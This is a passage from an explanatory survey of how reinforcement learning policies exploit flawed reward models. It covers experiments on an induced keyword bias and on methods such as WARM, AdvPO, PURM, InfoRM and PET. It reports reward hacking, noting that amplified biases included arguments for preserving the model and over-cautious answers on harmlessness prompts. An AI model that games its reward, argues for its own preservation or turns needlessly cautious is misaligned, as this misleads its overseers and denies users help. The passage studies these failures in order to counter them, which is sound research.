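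Giving the evaluator outside information worked much better. In another set of runs, Rentschler and Roberts went back to a single evaluator and showed it the correct answers to some of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable when they showed it answers to 10% of the problems and declined only slightly at 1%. Correct answers are easy to supply in mathematics, but a developer who wants to prevent padding in summaries has no comparable answer key.

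### A bias that comes from the policy's own responses

The policy can also cause shared errors, because it usually generates the responses that people compare, and the labels record which response is better but not why. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that if a policy's good answers all have some irrelevant feature, the reward model can learn to reward that feature.

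They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", it gave either a helpful, safe response that kept mentioning "AI" or a poor response that didn't mention it. They sampled four responses to each of 5,120 prompts and had GPT-4.1 rank them. They then trained the reward model on comparisons between the best and worst responses to each prompt.

In 41.21% of these pairs, only the preferred response contained the word "AI", and in 0.12%, only the rejected one did. For human raters, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%. The raters weren't choosing responses for the word itself. When GPT-4.1 compared pairs of responses with similar content, it preferred the version without "AI" in 79.4% of cases. Yet the reward model trained on its rankings preferred the version with "AI" in 76.9% of such pairs.

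Optimizing against this reward model made responses containing "AI" more common. Their share rose from 19% to 100% under PPO, and from 20% with one sample to 60% with 16 in best-of-n sampling. Response quality improved at the same time, so a developer who tracked only quality would not have noticed the problem. The same method also amplified nine other biases in best-of-n sampling, including promotion of particular brands, sexist claims and arguments for preserving the model.

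Hahm and colleagues then tested three methods designed to make reward models more robust. WARM averages the parameters of several reward models, InfoRM tries to discard information unrelated to preferences, and RRM adds training pairs that use responses to other prompts. In the table, the win rate is against the policy before PPO, so 50% means no improvement:

| Method | Prefers the "AI" version of similar responses | Responses with "AI" after PPO | Win rate after PPO |
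|---|---|---|---|
| WARM | 96.8% | 100% | over 90% |
| InfoRM | 87.0% | up to 59% | 64% |
| RRM | 62.6% | up to 67% | 70% |

WARM rewarded the keyword even more consistently than the standard reward model did. On average, both scored the "AI" version higher by almost the same amount (0.64 points for WARM and 0.61 for the standard model), but WARM's scores varied much less overall (a standard deviation of 0.97 compared with 1.68). One would expect this if averaging removes the noise of individual reward models but leaves their shared bias.

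InfoRM and RRM limited the spread of the keyword, but the policies also improved much less. In best-of-n sampling, all three methods gave almost the same results. As the number of samples increased, the keyword became more common and the win rate rose.

Hahm and colleagues didn't test an ensemble whose members had different pretraining runs, but those members would still learn from the same pairs. Even reward models without the bias didn't solve the problem. Four existing reward models that preferred the version without "AI" still made the keyword more common in best-of-n sampling, because most of the good responses the policy generated contained it.

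To separate the two causes, the researchers trained reward models on the biased comparisons and used them to train policies that lacked the built-in link between quality and the keyword. When the win rate peaked during PPO training, the share of responses containing "AI" had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% for one policy and from 11.0% to 15.0% for another. The biased data alone therefore increased use of the keyword, but much less than in the main experiment.

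Collecting new comparisons after each round of training eventually slowed the spread of the keyword. By the fifth round, both responses contained it in 65% of the comparisons, so the labels provided less information about it. But response quality also improved more slowly in that round.

Hahm and colleagues created the link between quality and the keyword on purpose, and they leave open whether anything similar arises in ordinary training. But even a weak link had an effect in their experiment. When the responses with "AI" were only slightly better than the others, best-of-16 sampling raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%. Their share didn't rise when the two kinds were about equally good.

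## Averaging the weights of several reward models

An ensemble of five reward models runs all five on every response. Averaging their parameters, or weights, merges them into one model that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024), short for "weight averaged reward models", introduced this method for reward models. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, the same method kept the bias towards "AI".

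### How the merging works

The procedure has three steps:

1. Start every reward model from the same pretrained language model and give them all the same final layer.
2. Fine-tune each one separately on the same preference data, with somewhat different settings.
3. Set each parameter of the merged model to the mean of that parameter across the fine-tuned models.

In the second step, Ramé and colleagues varied the order of the training examples, the learning rate and the dropout rate (the share of the network switched off at random during training). They also started the runs from checkpoints of the language model saved after 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps of training on good summaries.

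It is surprising that the third step works at all. Suppose a reward model scores a response as a × b × x, where x is some feature of the response and a and b are parameters. A model with a = b = 1 gives the same scores as one with a = b = −1, but their average has a = b = 0 and scores every response 0. Large networks also have many parameter settings that produce the same behaviour, and averaging two of them can destroy what both have learned.

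Starting from the same pretrained model avoids this because fine-tuning changes the parameters only slightly. If both runs start at a = b = 0.9, one might end at (1.1, 1.0) and the other at (1.0, 1.1). Each multiplies x by 1.1, and their average, (1.05, 1.05), multiplies it by 1.1025.

Researchers call this property linear mode connectivity. Two reward models have it if any weighted average of their parameters gives a model at least as accurate as the same weighted average of their accuracies. If one model is right on 76% of comparisons and the other on 75%, the model halfway between them should be right on at least 75.5%. Ramé and colleagues confirmed this for pairs of their reward models. Earlier work found that the property fails for networks trained from scratch, even when they start from the same random values.

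WARM therefore can't merge models from separate pretraining runs, even though such models made the best ensembles in *Helping or Herding?*. The models have to differ enough for averaging to help, but not so much that the averaged model stops working. Ramé and colleagues also tried averaging checkpoints from a single fine-tuning run, which takes less compute, but the result was less accurate.

### What the average keeps

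When a model's parameters change only slightly, its score changes almost linearly with them. The score from the averaged parameters is therefore close to the mean of the separate models' scores, and WARM should behave much like an ensemble that uses that mean. On 92,000 comparisons between summaries from new policies, the two methods were almost equally accurate. Both beat the individual models, but by less than a percentage point.

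When Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels, the merged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the mean of the separate models did, which suggests that it had memorized less. It was slightly less accurate on the correctly labelled training pairs but more accurate, by at most about two percentage points, on summaries from new policies.

To explain the difference, they analysed a simplified two-layer reward model. The first layer detects features of a response, and the second sets how much each one counts. Each training run learns a given feature with probability p, and a run that learns the feature acquires both the detector and the weight that uses it.

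Suppose one run in five learns a feature. Averaging the five models' scores leaves the feature with a fifth of its full effect. Averaging their parameters shrinks both the feature's detector and the weight on its output to a fifth, so the feature keeps only 1/25 of its effect. If a fraction p of runs learn a feature, averaging scores multiplies its effect by p, while averaging parameters multiplies it by p². A feature that every run learns keeps its full effect either way. Memorizing a wrong label tends to depend on quirks that differ between runs, so averaging parameters suppresses memorization more than averaging scores does.

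The simplified model exaggerates the effect. By the same reasoning, a network with L layers would multiply a feature's effect by p to the power L. With 20 layers, a feature that 90% of runs learned would keep only 12% of its effect, which is hard to reconcile with how similarly the two methods performed. But the predicted direction fits the results of the label-swapping test.

Averaging can also suppress a useful penalty that only one model applies. In the earlier example, four of five reward models gave an exploit about 1.95 and the fifth gave it −0.5, perhaps because only the fifth had learned to recognize the fault. The mean score is 1.46. In the two-layer model, averaging the parameters would shrink the fifth model's penalty from 2.45 points to about 0.1, for a score of 1.85. Worst-case optimization would use the fifth model's score of −0.5. Whether a developer should rely on the outlying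 model depends on whether it has learned to detect a real fault or memorized a bad label.

### The summarization experiments

Ramé and colleagues tested WARM on summarizing Reddit posts. A large language model, PaLM-L, labelled the preference data in place of human raters. The reward models came from the smallest PaLM size in the study, and the policy was one size larger. The researchers trained ten reward models, ranked them by accuracy on summaries from new policies, and merged the best two, the best six or all ten.

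A larger reward model provided the "control reward", which serves the same purpose as a gold reward. This model matched the labels on 80.1% of the comparisons between new summaries. PaLM-L also compared pairs of summaries directly.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 1,000 summaries per post, WARM achieved a higher control reward than either of the two best single models or the mean of their scores. Merging six models worked better than merging two, and the summaries that the six-model version selected won up to 92.5% of comparisons with randomly chosen ones. Performance kept improving as n increased, but picking the best of 1,000 summaries moves the distribution by at most 5.9 nats.

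Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further, with KL divergences in the hundreds of nats. When a single reward model guided training, the control reward rose and then collapsed. Merging more models raised the peak and delayed the collapse, although going from six to ten delayed the collapse without raising the peak. Ramé and colleagues suspect that the last four models added little because they were individually less accurate. WARM also kept its advantage when a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

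After 3,500 steps, the policy trained with six merged models won 99.8% of comparisons with the policy before reinforcement learning. It also won 79.4% against a policy trained for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model. As in Coste and colleagues' experiments, the evaluation could miss errors that came from the labels, because PaLM-L both labelled the training data and judged the comparisons.

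The best KL coefficient was lower with WARM than with a single reward model. As with Coste and colleagues' ensembles, a more reliable reward let the policy move further from its starting point before quality fell.

### Compared with averaging the scores

Merging saves memory and computation during policy training, but the developer still has to fine-tune every reward model that goes into the average. The runs don't need to communicate with one another, so she can do them in parallel or on separate machines.

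The experiments don't settle whether WARM gives a better reward than an ensemble of the same size. Ramé and colleagues averaged the scores of only two models, because larger ensembles took too much computation, so they did not compare six merged models with the mean score of six separate ones. With two models, WARM did clearly better in reinforcement learning, and the policy trained on the ensemble started to overoptimize early.

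Merging also discards the disagreement between the models. A developer who has only the merged model can't take the lowest score or subtract a multiple of the variance. Ramé and colleagues note that the plain mean often does about as well as these rules, but it did not for the policies that Coste and colleagues trained with PPO.

### No allowance for gaming

Jury raises her threshold because she has worked out how far people will go to meet it, whereas WARM uses no estimate of how the policy will respond to the reward or of which features of a response are easy to fake.

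The closest match in strategic classification is Frankel and Kartik's advice to put less weight on data that people can manipulate. WARM also reduces the weight of some features, but these are the ones that few training runs learn, which needn't be the easiest to manipulate. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every run has learned to reward length, for example, WARM will probably reward it too.

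WARM mainly reduces ordinary estimation error, which Jury would face even if nobody gamed her rule. This can still delay overoptimization, because a policy trained to get high scores also learns to produce responses that the reward model happens to overrate.

Suppose 100 responses are equally good, and a reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the model will overrate the highest-scoring response by about 2.5 points. If six models make independent errors, averaging them cuts this to about 1.0. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, as Afrin and Shihab's measurements of a real ensemble imply, the average still overrates its highest-scoring response by about 2.0.

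Because the accidental errors are smaller, more of the policy's early gains come from real improvements. The errors that all the models share remain, and a policy that trains for long enough can still exploit them. That would explain why merging more models delayed the collapse in the control reward but did not prevent it.

Ramé and colleagues also suggest that averaging could make reinforcement learning more stable. If the merged reward depends less on quirks of individual runs, small changes in wording should cause fewer sudden jumps in the score. They cite earlier research on smooth rewards but didn't measure smoothness themselves.

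WARM partly accounts for optimized policies when it selects the models to merge. Some of the summaries used to rank the ten reward models came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning, so the ranking favours reward models that remain accurate on that kind of text. This is a little like Jury testing several draft rules on people who have already gamed an earlier one, though she would still be choosing among rules that don't account for gaming.

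### Later comparisons

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, tested WARM and the ensemble rules on the same model, Llama3-8B. Their own method, EPPO, uses the policy's activations and leaves the reward model unchanged. They found that the total size of the activations dropped unusually sharply across the policy's last layer for responses that exploited the reward. EPPO subtracts a penalty from the reward when this drop differs from its value before reinforcement learning.

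GPT-4 compared EPPO's responses with those from each alternative. The next table gives each alternative's score against EPPO, counting a tie as half a win, so 50% would mean that the two did equally well:

| Alternative to EPPO | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts | AlpacaFarm instructions | Reddit summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model, plain PPO | 15.5% | 16.0% | 22.0% | 23.5% | 19.3% |
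| Single reward model, KL penalty | 26.0% | 37.5% | 34.5% | 30.5% | 32.1% |
| Mean of five reward models | 22.5% | 22.5% | 29.5% | 34.0% | 27.1% |
| WCO, five reward models | 33.5% | 25.0% | 39.0% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| UWO, five reward models | 25.5% | 24.0% | 36.0% | 42.0% | 31.9% |
| WARM, six reward models | 27.5% | 29.0% | 33.0% | 40.0% | 32.4% |

WARM did better than the mean on all four sets of prompts, and about as well on average as the two pessimistic rules. It also has the advantage of needing only one model at run time. However, a single reward model with a well-chosen KL penalty did just as well on average, without training any extra reward models.

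GPT-4 never judged WARM directly against the ensembles, and two methods with similar scores against EPPO could still differ when compared with each other. Miao and colleagues also looked for reward hacking using a detector that flags responses with unusual internal representations. WARM and the ensembles all produced fewer flagged responses than a single reward model did, but none eliminated reward hacking.

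*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026; first published in December 2025) averages weights within a single reward model. It makes eight copies of the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. One copy, the shared expert, is always active, and a small router selects two, four or six of the other seven for each token. After training on preference data, the method merges all eight copies into one, which returns the model to its original size. The shared expert gets 75% of the weight, and a short calibration on 1,000 preference pairs sets how the rest is divided among the other copies.

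Fu and Xue trained 1.1-billion-parameter policies with PPO and compared their method with four-model ensembles and a three-model version of WARM. Versions of their method with four or six selected experts generally achieved higher gold scores than the ensembles and WARM. Their gold scores still declined after peaking but stayed well above those for a single reward model.

The method was also faster than an ensemble. Training took about two hours, compared with one hour for a single reward model and four for the ensemble. Scoring a batch of responses took 0.38 seconds, the same as for a single model, while the ensemble took 1.54 seconds.

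Direct comparisons of the responses showed a smaller advantage. With GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, the six-expert version won 22.0% of comparisons with the mean ensemble, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. The four-expert version lost to the mean ensemble more often than it won. Fu and Xue did not report win rates against WARM.

Their reward models were also weak. The single model agreed with human choices on only 44.6% of helpfulness comparisons, which is worse than guessing, and the six-expert version reached 57.6%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from starting with a better reward model. It is also unclear whether merging itself makes the reward harder to exploit. With six selected experts, the gold score generally kept rising throughout training when the researchers left the experts unmerged, but with the merged model it reached a higher peak and then declined.

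### Use in released models

Developers of major open-weight models have adopted weight averaging. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta averaged models trained with different data or settings at several stages, including reward modelling. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind used an improved version of WARM to train Gemma 3.

This shows that the method is practical at scale, but not how much it reduces overoptimization. Google DeepMind attributes Gemma 3's gains in mathematics, chat and other tasks to its whole post-training recipe, which changed several things at once. The merged reward models, trained on human feedback, were only one source of reward. The developers also used feedback from running the model's code and checked its mathematical answers against known solutions.

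## Uncertainty penalties without a full ensemble

A developer who merges her reward models, or trains only one, cannot use disagreement between models to estimate uncertainty. But a single model still contains information about which responses resemble its training data, and *Helping or Herding?* recommended taking that information into account.

Some methods estimate a reward model's uncertainty from how precisely the preference data determine the weights of its last layer, and others train the model to predict a range of scores. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison by researchers at ETH Zurich, found that the reward model's size and the model it started from affected the results most. It measured accuracy and calibration but did not train policies.

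### Uncertainty from the last layer

A reward model converts a prompt and response into a long list of numbers, its last-layer features e, and computes the score as a weighted sum of them, φᵀe. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, argue that the features generalize well because they draw on pretraining with vast amounts of text. The weights φ depend much more on the preference data, so they are the likelier source of error. The uncertainty of a score is then

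U = b √(eᵀM⁻¹e), where M = cI + the sum of eeᵀ over all responses in the preference data.

M records how much data there is in each direction of the feature space. The constant c keeps M invertible, and b sets how large an error to allow for. The developer has to invert M only once, so computing U for a new response takes little time.

Suppose there are only two features and c = 1. The data contain 99 responses with features (1, 0) and three with features (0, 1). M then has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so U = b √(e₁²/100 + e₂²/4). If both weights are 1 and b = 1, two new responses compare as follows:

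| Response | Features | Score | U | Score minus U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Unfamiliar | (0.5, 2) | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The unfamiliar response scores higher, but mainly because of a feature that only three training responses had. Subtracting U puts the familiar response first, and this holds for any b above about 0.62.

The formula comes from a theorem that bounds the gap between the learned reward and the true one. The theorem assumes an infinitely wide network and allows an additional constant error, so in practice the developer has to tune b.

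M also counts single responses, whereas preference data only give information about differences between responses. For example, if raters had compared refusals only with other refusals, the weight on refusing could appear well known under U even though the data don't determine it.

### An adversary that changes the weights

The simplest way to use U is to subtract it from the reward for each response. Zhang and colleagues' method, AdvPO, instead imagines an adversary who can change the weights a little to make the policy look as bad as possible. The policy maximizes

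min over φ of [average score of its responses − average score of reference responses] − β × KL divergence,

where the adversary can choose any φ for which (φ − φ̂)ᵀM(φ − φ̂) ≤ b², and φ̂ stands for the trained weights. The reference responses can be any reasonably good answers. In the experiments they were the preferred responses in the data.

This problem has an exact solution. If g is the policy's average features minus those of the reference responses, the adversary chooses

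φ = φ̂ − b M⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g),

which lowers the policy's advantage over the reference responses by b √(gᵀM⁻¹g).

In the two-feature example, suppose the policy has moved by g = (1, 1). The adversary then lowers the weight on the well-documented feature from 1 to 0.98 and the weight on the other feature from 1 to 0.51.

This resembles Frankel and Kartik's advice to put less weight on the data that are easiest to manipulate. Halving the whole reward would only have the same effect as doubling β, but halving one weight changes which responses the policy prefers. The discount also depends on where the policy has moved, so AdvPO partly accounts for how the policy responds to the reward. But like weight averaging, it doesn't specifically target the features that are easiest to fake.

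AdvPO is also less pessimistic than subtracting U from each reward. Ignoring the reference responses, suppose a policy answers one prompt with features (1, 2) and another with (1, −2). Each answer has an uncertainty of about 1.0, but their average, (1, 0), has an uncertainty of only 0.1. If the second weight is too high, the model overrates the first answer and underrates the second by the same amount, so the errors cancel. The errors add up only when the policy shifts its responses in a consistent direction, as it does when it learns to exploit a reward.

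### How AdvPO performed

Zhang and colleagues tested the method using 13-billion-parameter gold reward models, with a policy and a proxy reward model of 7 billion parameters each. They reversed 30% of the training labels and ran PPO for 1,500 steps without a KL penalty. On both dialogue and Reddit summaries, the gold reward rose and then fell under ordinary PPO but stayed high under AdvPO, and the AdvPO policy remained close to its starting point.

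U also grew as the gap between the proxy and gold rewards widened. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models, with about as many parameters in total, tracked the gap less well, especially on summaries.

In a second experiment, the reward models learned from human preferences. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders, and three people decided the cases where it was inconsistent or declared a tie. The table shows how often AdvPO won and lost on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 posts:

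| Opponent | Dialogue, won–lost | Summaries, won–lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31%–20% | 75%–18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5%–25% | 55%–39% |
| U subtracted from each reward | 36%–24.5% | 67%–30% |
| Penalized ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models | 43%–30.5% | 77%–20% |
| Penalized ensemble of five LoRA models | 65.5%–19% | 84%–16% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5%–30.5% | 74%–17% |

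Much of AdvPO's success on summaries comes from the reference responses. Without them, AdvPO did about as badly against the full method as ordinary PPO did. The fairest test of the adversary itself is therefore to compare the full method with PPO that also used reference responses. The full method led by about 10 points on dialogue and 16 on summaries, both slightly less than two standard errors.

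AdvPO also had a better rule for choosing the final model. For PPO, the researchers kept the version with the highest reward on validation prompts, but high reward is a poor guide once a policy has learned to exploit it. For AdvPO, they also required that uncertainty had not kept rising.

A penalty lowers the rewards, which can act like a lower learning rate, so the researchers scaled the penalized rewards back up to their original average. This makes it less likely that AdvPO helped merely by weakening the optimization.

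### Predicting a distribution of rewards

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model, PURM, to estimate its own uncertainty. PURM treats a response's score as normally distributed and has two output layers, one for the mean μ and one for the standard deviation s. The probability that people prefer response A to response B is the average of σ(z), where σ is the logistic function and z is normally distributed with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance s_A² + s_B².

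The model can learn the spreads from ordinary preference pairs. If it scores the preferred response 2 points below the other, it gives the actual choice a probability of 12% when there is no spread and 22% when z has a standard deviation of 2. A larger spread therefore reduces the loss on pairs that the model gets wrong. On pairs that it gets right by 2 points, the same spread lowers the probability from 88% to 78%, so a smaller spread gives a lower loss.

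PURM doesn't use s directly as its measure of uncertainty, because the same spread matters less when scores are far apart. It uses the overlap between two responses' distributions,

√(2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²))).

When both spreads are 2, the overlap is 0.88 for means 2 points apart and 0.14 for means 8 points apart. During training, the method averages each response's overlap with up to a million recent responses and subtracts 10 times that average from the response's mean score.

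This measure treats a response that scores far above all the others as certain unless its own spread is very large, because it overlaps with almost none of them. An exploit with an extreme score could therefore avoid the penalty until the policy had produced many like it.

Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy with PPO, using 8-billion-parameter Llama reward models. GPT-4o-mini compared the policy's answers with GPT-4o's. The table shows when each policy's win rate peaked, and how high:

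| Reward | Training step at peak | Win rate at peak |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Mean of five reward models | 896 | 47.0% |
| WCO, five reward models | 896 | 50.3% |
| UWO, five reward models | 896 | 47.8% |
| Yan and colleagues' multi-head model | 832 | 40.7% |
| RRM (extra pairs with responses to other prompts) | 576 | 49.2% |
| PURM | 960 | 54.7% |

The five-model ensembles delayed the decline in win rate but hardly raised its peak. With PURM, the policy improved for 50% longer than with the single reward model and reached a win rate 5.6 points higher, and PURM needed only roughly as much compute as one model.

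Most of this seems to come from the penalty. Without it, PURM did about as well as the single reward model. Raising the penalty weight from 10 to 50 kept the policy from learning a stable strategy. Sun and colleagues also tried drawing each reward at random from the predicted distribution. This leaves the expected reward unchanged, as a lottery between reward models does, and worked less well than the penalty.

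### Distance from the initial policy's responses

InfoRM, one of the methods Hahm and colleagues tested against the "AI" keyword, limits what a reward model can use to score a response. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) adds a distance penalty to InfoRM.

The reward model first compresses each response into a short list of numbers with some random noise, and computes the score from that list. Training rewards accurate predictions of human choices and penalizes the information the list retains about the response. Keeping a feature therefore improves the training objective only if the gain in prediction outweighs the added penalty. This can remove irrelevant details, but not a feature such as length that correlated with people's choices.

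The researchers then compress responses from the policy as it was before reinforcement learning, and compute their mean m and covariance matrix S. For a new response with compressed features s, the penalty is a multiple of

√((s − m)ᵀS⁻¹(s − m)).

This Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a response is, given how much the initial policy's responses vary in each direction. The formula resembles AdvPO's uncertainty, but it measures distance from the initial policy's responses instead of from the preference data. It is therefore more like a KL penalty, except that rewording a response adds little to the penalty if its compressed features stay the same.

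Miao and colleagues tested the method with PPO on four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Here is how InfoRM with the distance penalty did on Llama3-8B, according to GPT-4:

| Opponent | Helpfulness, won–lost | Harmlessness, won–lost |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 41.7%–19.8% | 72.9%–5.6% |
| Single reward model, KL penalty | 71.2%–6.9% | 42.1%–18.8% |
| Mean of an ensemble | 38.1%–20.8% | 56.3%–9.3% |
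| WCO | 37.8%–20.9% | 55.7%–10.7% |
| UWO | 39.3%–20.1% | 58.1%–8.4% |
| WARM | 48.8%–15.5% | 59.2%–7.7% |
| InfoRM, no penalty | 25.8%–20.8% | 43.6%–17.9% |
| InfoRM, KL penalty | 62.4%–16.8% | 32.0%–26.0% |

The distance penalty helped most on harmlessness prompts, where policies are more prone to reward hacking, for instance by becoming too cautious. There was no gold reward, so the researchers used GPT-4 to judge quality during training. Quality fell markedly late in training with a single reward model. With InfoRM alone, it stayed steady on helpfulness prompts but still fell somewhat on harmlessness prompts. Adding the distance penalty made training more stable. A KL penalty also prevented the decline but left the policy much less helpful.

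The penalty made less difference when the researchers used twice as many helpfulness prompts as harmlessness prompts, which lowers the risk of reward hacking. In this setting, InfoRM with the penalty beat InfoRM without it 26.3% to 24.0% on helpfulness and 28.5% to 19.8% on harmlessness.

Responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were much further from the initial policy's responses than other responses were. But an exploit can also be something the initial policy already does. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, the policy mentioned "AI" fairly often before PPO, so a distance penalty would probably have done little to stop the mentions from becoming more frequent.

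### When disagreement predicts quality

These methods penalize every response at least slightly, which makes sense only if uncertain responses tend to be worse. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues at NVIDIA tested this in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025). They trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models with different random seeds on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The correlation between the models' uncertainty and the gold score was −0.05 on responses from the initial policy and −0.70 on responses from a policy trained to find faults in the first model.

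Squaring these figures shows that a linear relationship with uncertainty accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in gold score for ordinary responses and 49% for adversarial ones. Penalizing uncertainty among ordinary responses therefore adds mostly noise. For example, if two good answers score 1.2 and 1.1 and their penalties are 0.3 and 0.1, the worse answer gets the higher final score. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that penalizing uncertainty directly throughout training is not ideal.

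The second correlation is harder to interpret because the paper uses one symbol for both the disagreement between the models and the first model's score minus a multiple of the second's. If the correlation is for the latter, it may partly just reflect that the second model correctly gave bad responses low scores.

A penalty on every response can still work when the correlation among ordinary responses is weak. When Zhang and colleagues subtracted U from each reward, the resulting policy beat ordinary PPO by 33.5% to 27% on dialogue and 50% to 30% on summaries. The form of the penalty can also reduce the noise. UWO penalizes the variance, so at λ = 0.5 a standard deviation of 0.1 between the models lowers the reward by only 0.005 points, while a standard deviation of 1 lowers it by 0.5. AdvPO reduces the noise differently, because uncertainties that point in different directions largely cancel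 out.

Hahami and colleagues add that a penalty is useful only if the uncertainty estimate reflects how wrong the reward model may be. Ordinary preference labels make this harder because they record a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same way. The researchers suggest using AI judges that also report how confident they are.

### Penalizing only the most uncertain samples

*GARDO* applies a KL penalty only where the reward looks unreliable. It tests this method on image generators, mainly Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and not on language models.

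To find unreliable rewards, the method ranks the images in each batch by the proxy reward and by two small auxiliary reward models. An image's uncertainty is the share of the batch it outscores on the proxy minus the average share it outscores on the auxiliary models. If an image outscores 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 20% and 30% on the auxiliary models, its uncertainty is 0.70. The KL penalty applies only to roughly the most uncertain 10% of images. Unlike ordinary disagreement, this measure is high only when the proxy ranks an image higher than the auxiliary models do.

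The method also updates the reference model periodically and gives larger rewards to good images that differ from the rest of their group. In one task the proxy reward measured how accurately an image displayed a given text, and in the other whether it showed the right objects. HPSv3, a model of human preferences that played no part in training, provides a separate measure of quality:

| Training | Text: proxy | Text: HPSv3 | Objects: proxy | Objects: HPSv3 |
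|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No KL penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| Selective KL penalty and updated reference | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| Full method, with diversity bonus | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

The text models trained for 600 steps and the object models for 2,000. With the selective penalty, the proxy reward rose about as fast as with no penalty, and the penalty prevented much of the loss in quality. Penalizing every image preserved quality better on both tasks but produced a lower proxy reward. On the object task, even the full method ended below the untrained model on HPSv3. When training on the text task continued to 1,400 steps, the proxy reward reached 0.96 and HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51.

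These results don't isolate the effect of selecting which images to penalize. The selective penalty had a coefficient of 0.04, compared with 0.01 for the penalty on every image, and updating the reference model may also have helped. The auxiliary models add information that a single reward model cannot supply. A gate that selects only a tenth of the samples could also miss most exploits once they become common.

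A more gradual alternative is to give uncertain rewards less influence on training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) does this for language models trained with GRPO, which standardizes the rewards within a group and can magnify unreliable differences between them. The method estimates a range for each reward and gives responses with wider ranges less influence on the policy. On three preference datasets, it reduced reward hacking and improved response quality compared with standard GRPO.

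## Training a reward model to score its own best responses lower

Uncertainty penalties leave the reward model unchanged and subtract from its scores during policy training. A developer could instead make the reward model itself pessimistic before policy training begins. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* with a method called pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET). PET finds the responses that the reward model scores highest among many samples and trains it to score them lower, provided it still predicts people's choices well. PET is the closest counterpart to Jury's raised threshold, which she sets by working out how people will respond to it.

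### The objective

PET looks for the reward model r that minimizes

[average score of best-of-n responses − average score of reference responses] + w × loss on the preference data.

The best-of-n responses are the ones that r scores highest among n samples from a base policy. The reference responses come from the policy before reinforcement learning. The difference in brackets is the relative score. Without the reference responses, the reward model could lower the total by subtracting a constant from every score, which would not change how it ranks responses. The loss is the usual one for training reward models, and w sets how much the fit to the data matters. Xu and colleagues call this weight β, but it is not the KL coefficient.

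Suppose reward model A has a loss of 0.50 and gives its best-of-n responses a relative score of 2.0, while reward model B has a loss of 0.52 and a relative score of 0.2. The totals are 2.0 + 0.50w for A and 0.2 + 0.52w for B, so the objective favours B unless w exceeds 90. At w = 10, the value in the experiments, A's total is 7.0 and B's is 5.4. The two models fit the data almost equally well. A loss of 0.50 corresponds to giving the actual choice a probability of 60.7%, and 0.52 to 59.5%. The data therefore provide little support for the much higher relative score A gives its own best responses.

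Worst-case optimization takes the lowest score from a handful of reward models. PET in effect looks for the reward model that rates its own best responses lowest, among all those of a given design that fit the data about equally well. This could help with some of the errors that an ensemble's members share. Five models may all overrate an exploit because they extrapolate in the same way. But if the data don't determine the exploit's score, some other model would fit just as well and score it low, and PET can move towards that model.

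### Why best-of-n makes the problem easier

PET's objective is a minimax problem. The reward model is the leader, and the policy responds by maximizing the score the reward model gives it. The developer wants the reward model for which this maximum is lowest, after accounting for how well the reward model fits its training data. Training two models against each other this way is often unstable because the policy has to learn from a reward that keeps changing.

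Best-of-n sampling avoids this because there is no policy to train. Every selection rule chooses from the same n samples, so no rule can get a higher score under r than one that picks the sample r scores highest. The policy's best response to r is therefore best-of-n sampling with r.

It also makes the gradient easy to compute. The developer can treat the selected response as fixed and differentiate only its score, which avoids the difficult task of working out how adjusting r changes the selection. This works because the selection changes only when two responses have equal scores, so the switch itself has no effect on the highest score.

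Xu and colleagues start with an ordinary reward model and repeat these steps:

1. Take a batch of comparisons from the preference data.
2. For each prompt, draw n responses from the base policy and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest.
3. Draw another response to each prompt from the reference policy.
4. Subtract the reference response's score from the selected response's score, and add w times the loss on the batch.
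5. Adjust the reward model to lower this total.

Each round uses the updated model to select responses. Once an exploit's score has fallen far enough, other responses score higher and PET starts lowering their scores instead. The developer then optimizes a policy against the finished reward model in the usual way.

PET lowers the scores of the selected responses whether they are good or bad, because it has no new information about their quality. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes a similar minimax objective that targets only mistakes. It minimizes the largest gap between predicted and true reward that any policy could produce. But measuring that gap requires people to judge the policy's responses, while PET needs only the comparisons the developer already has.

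### Choosing the weight

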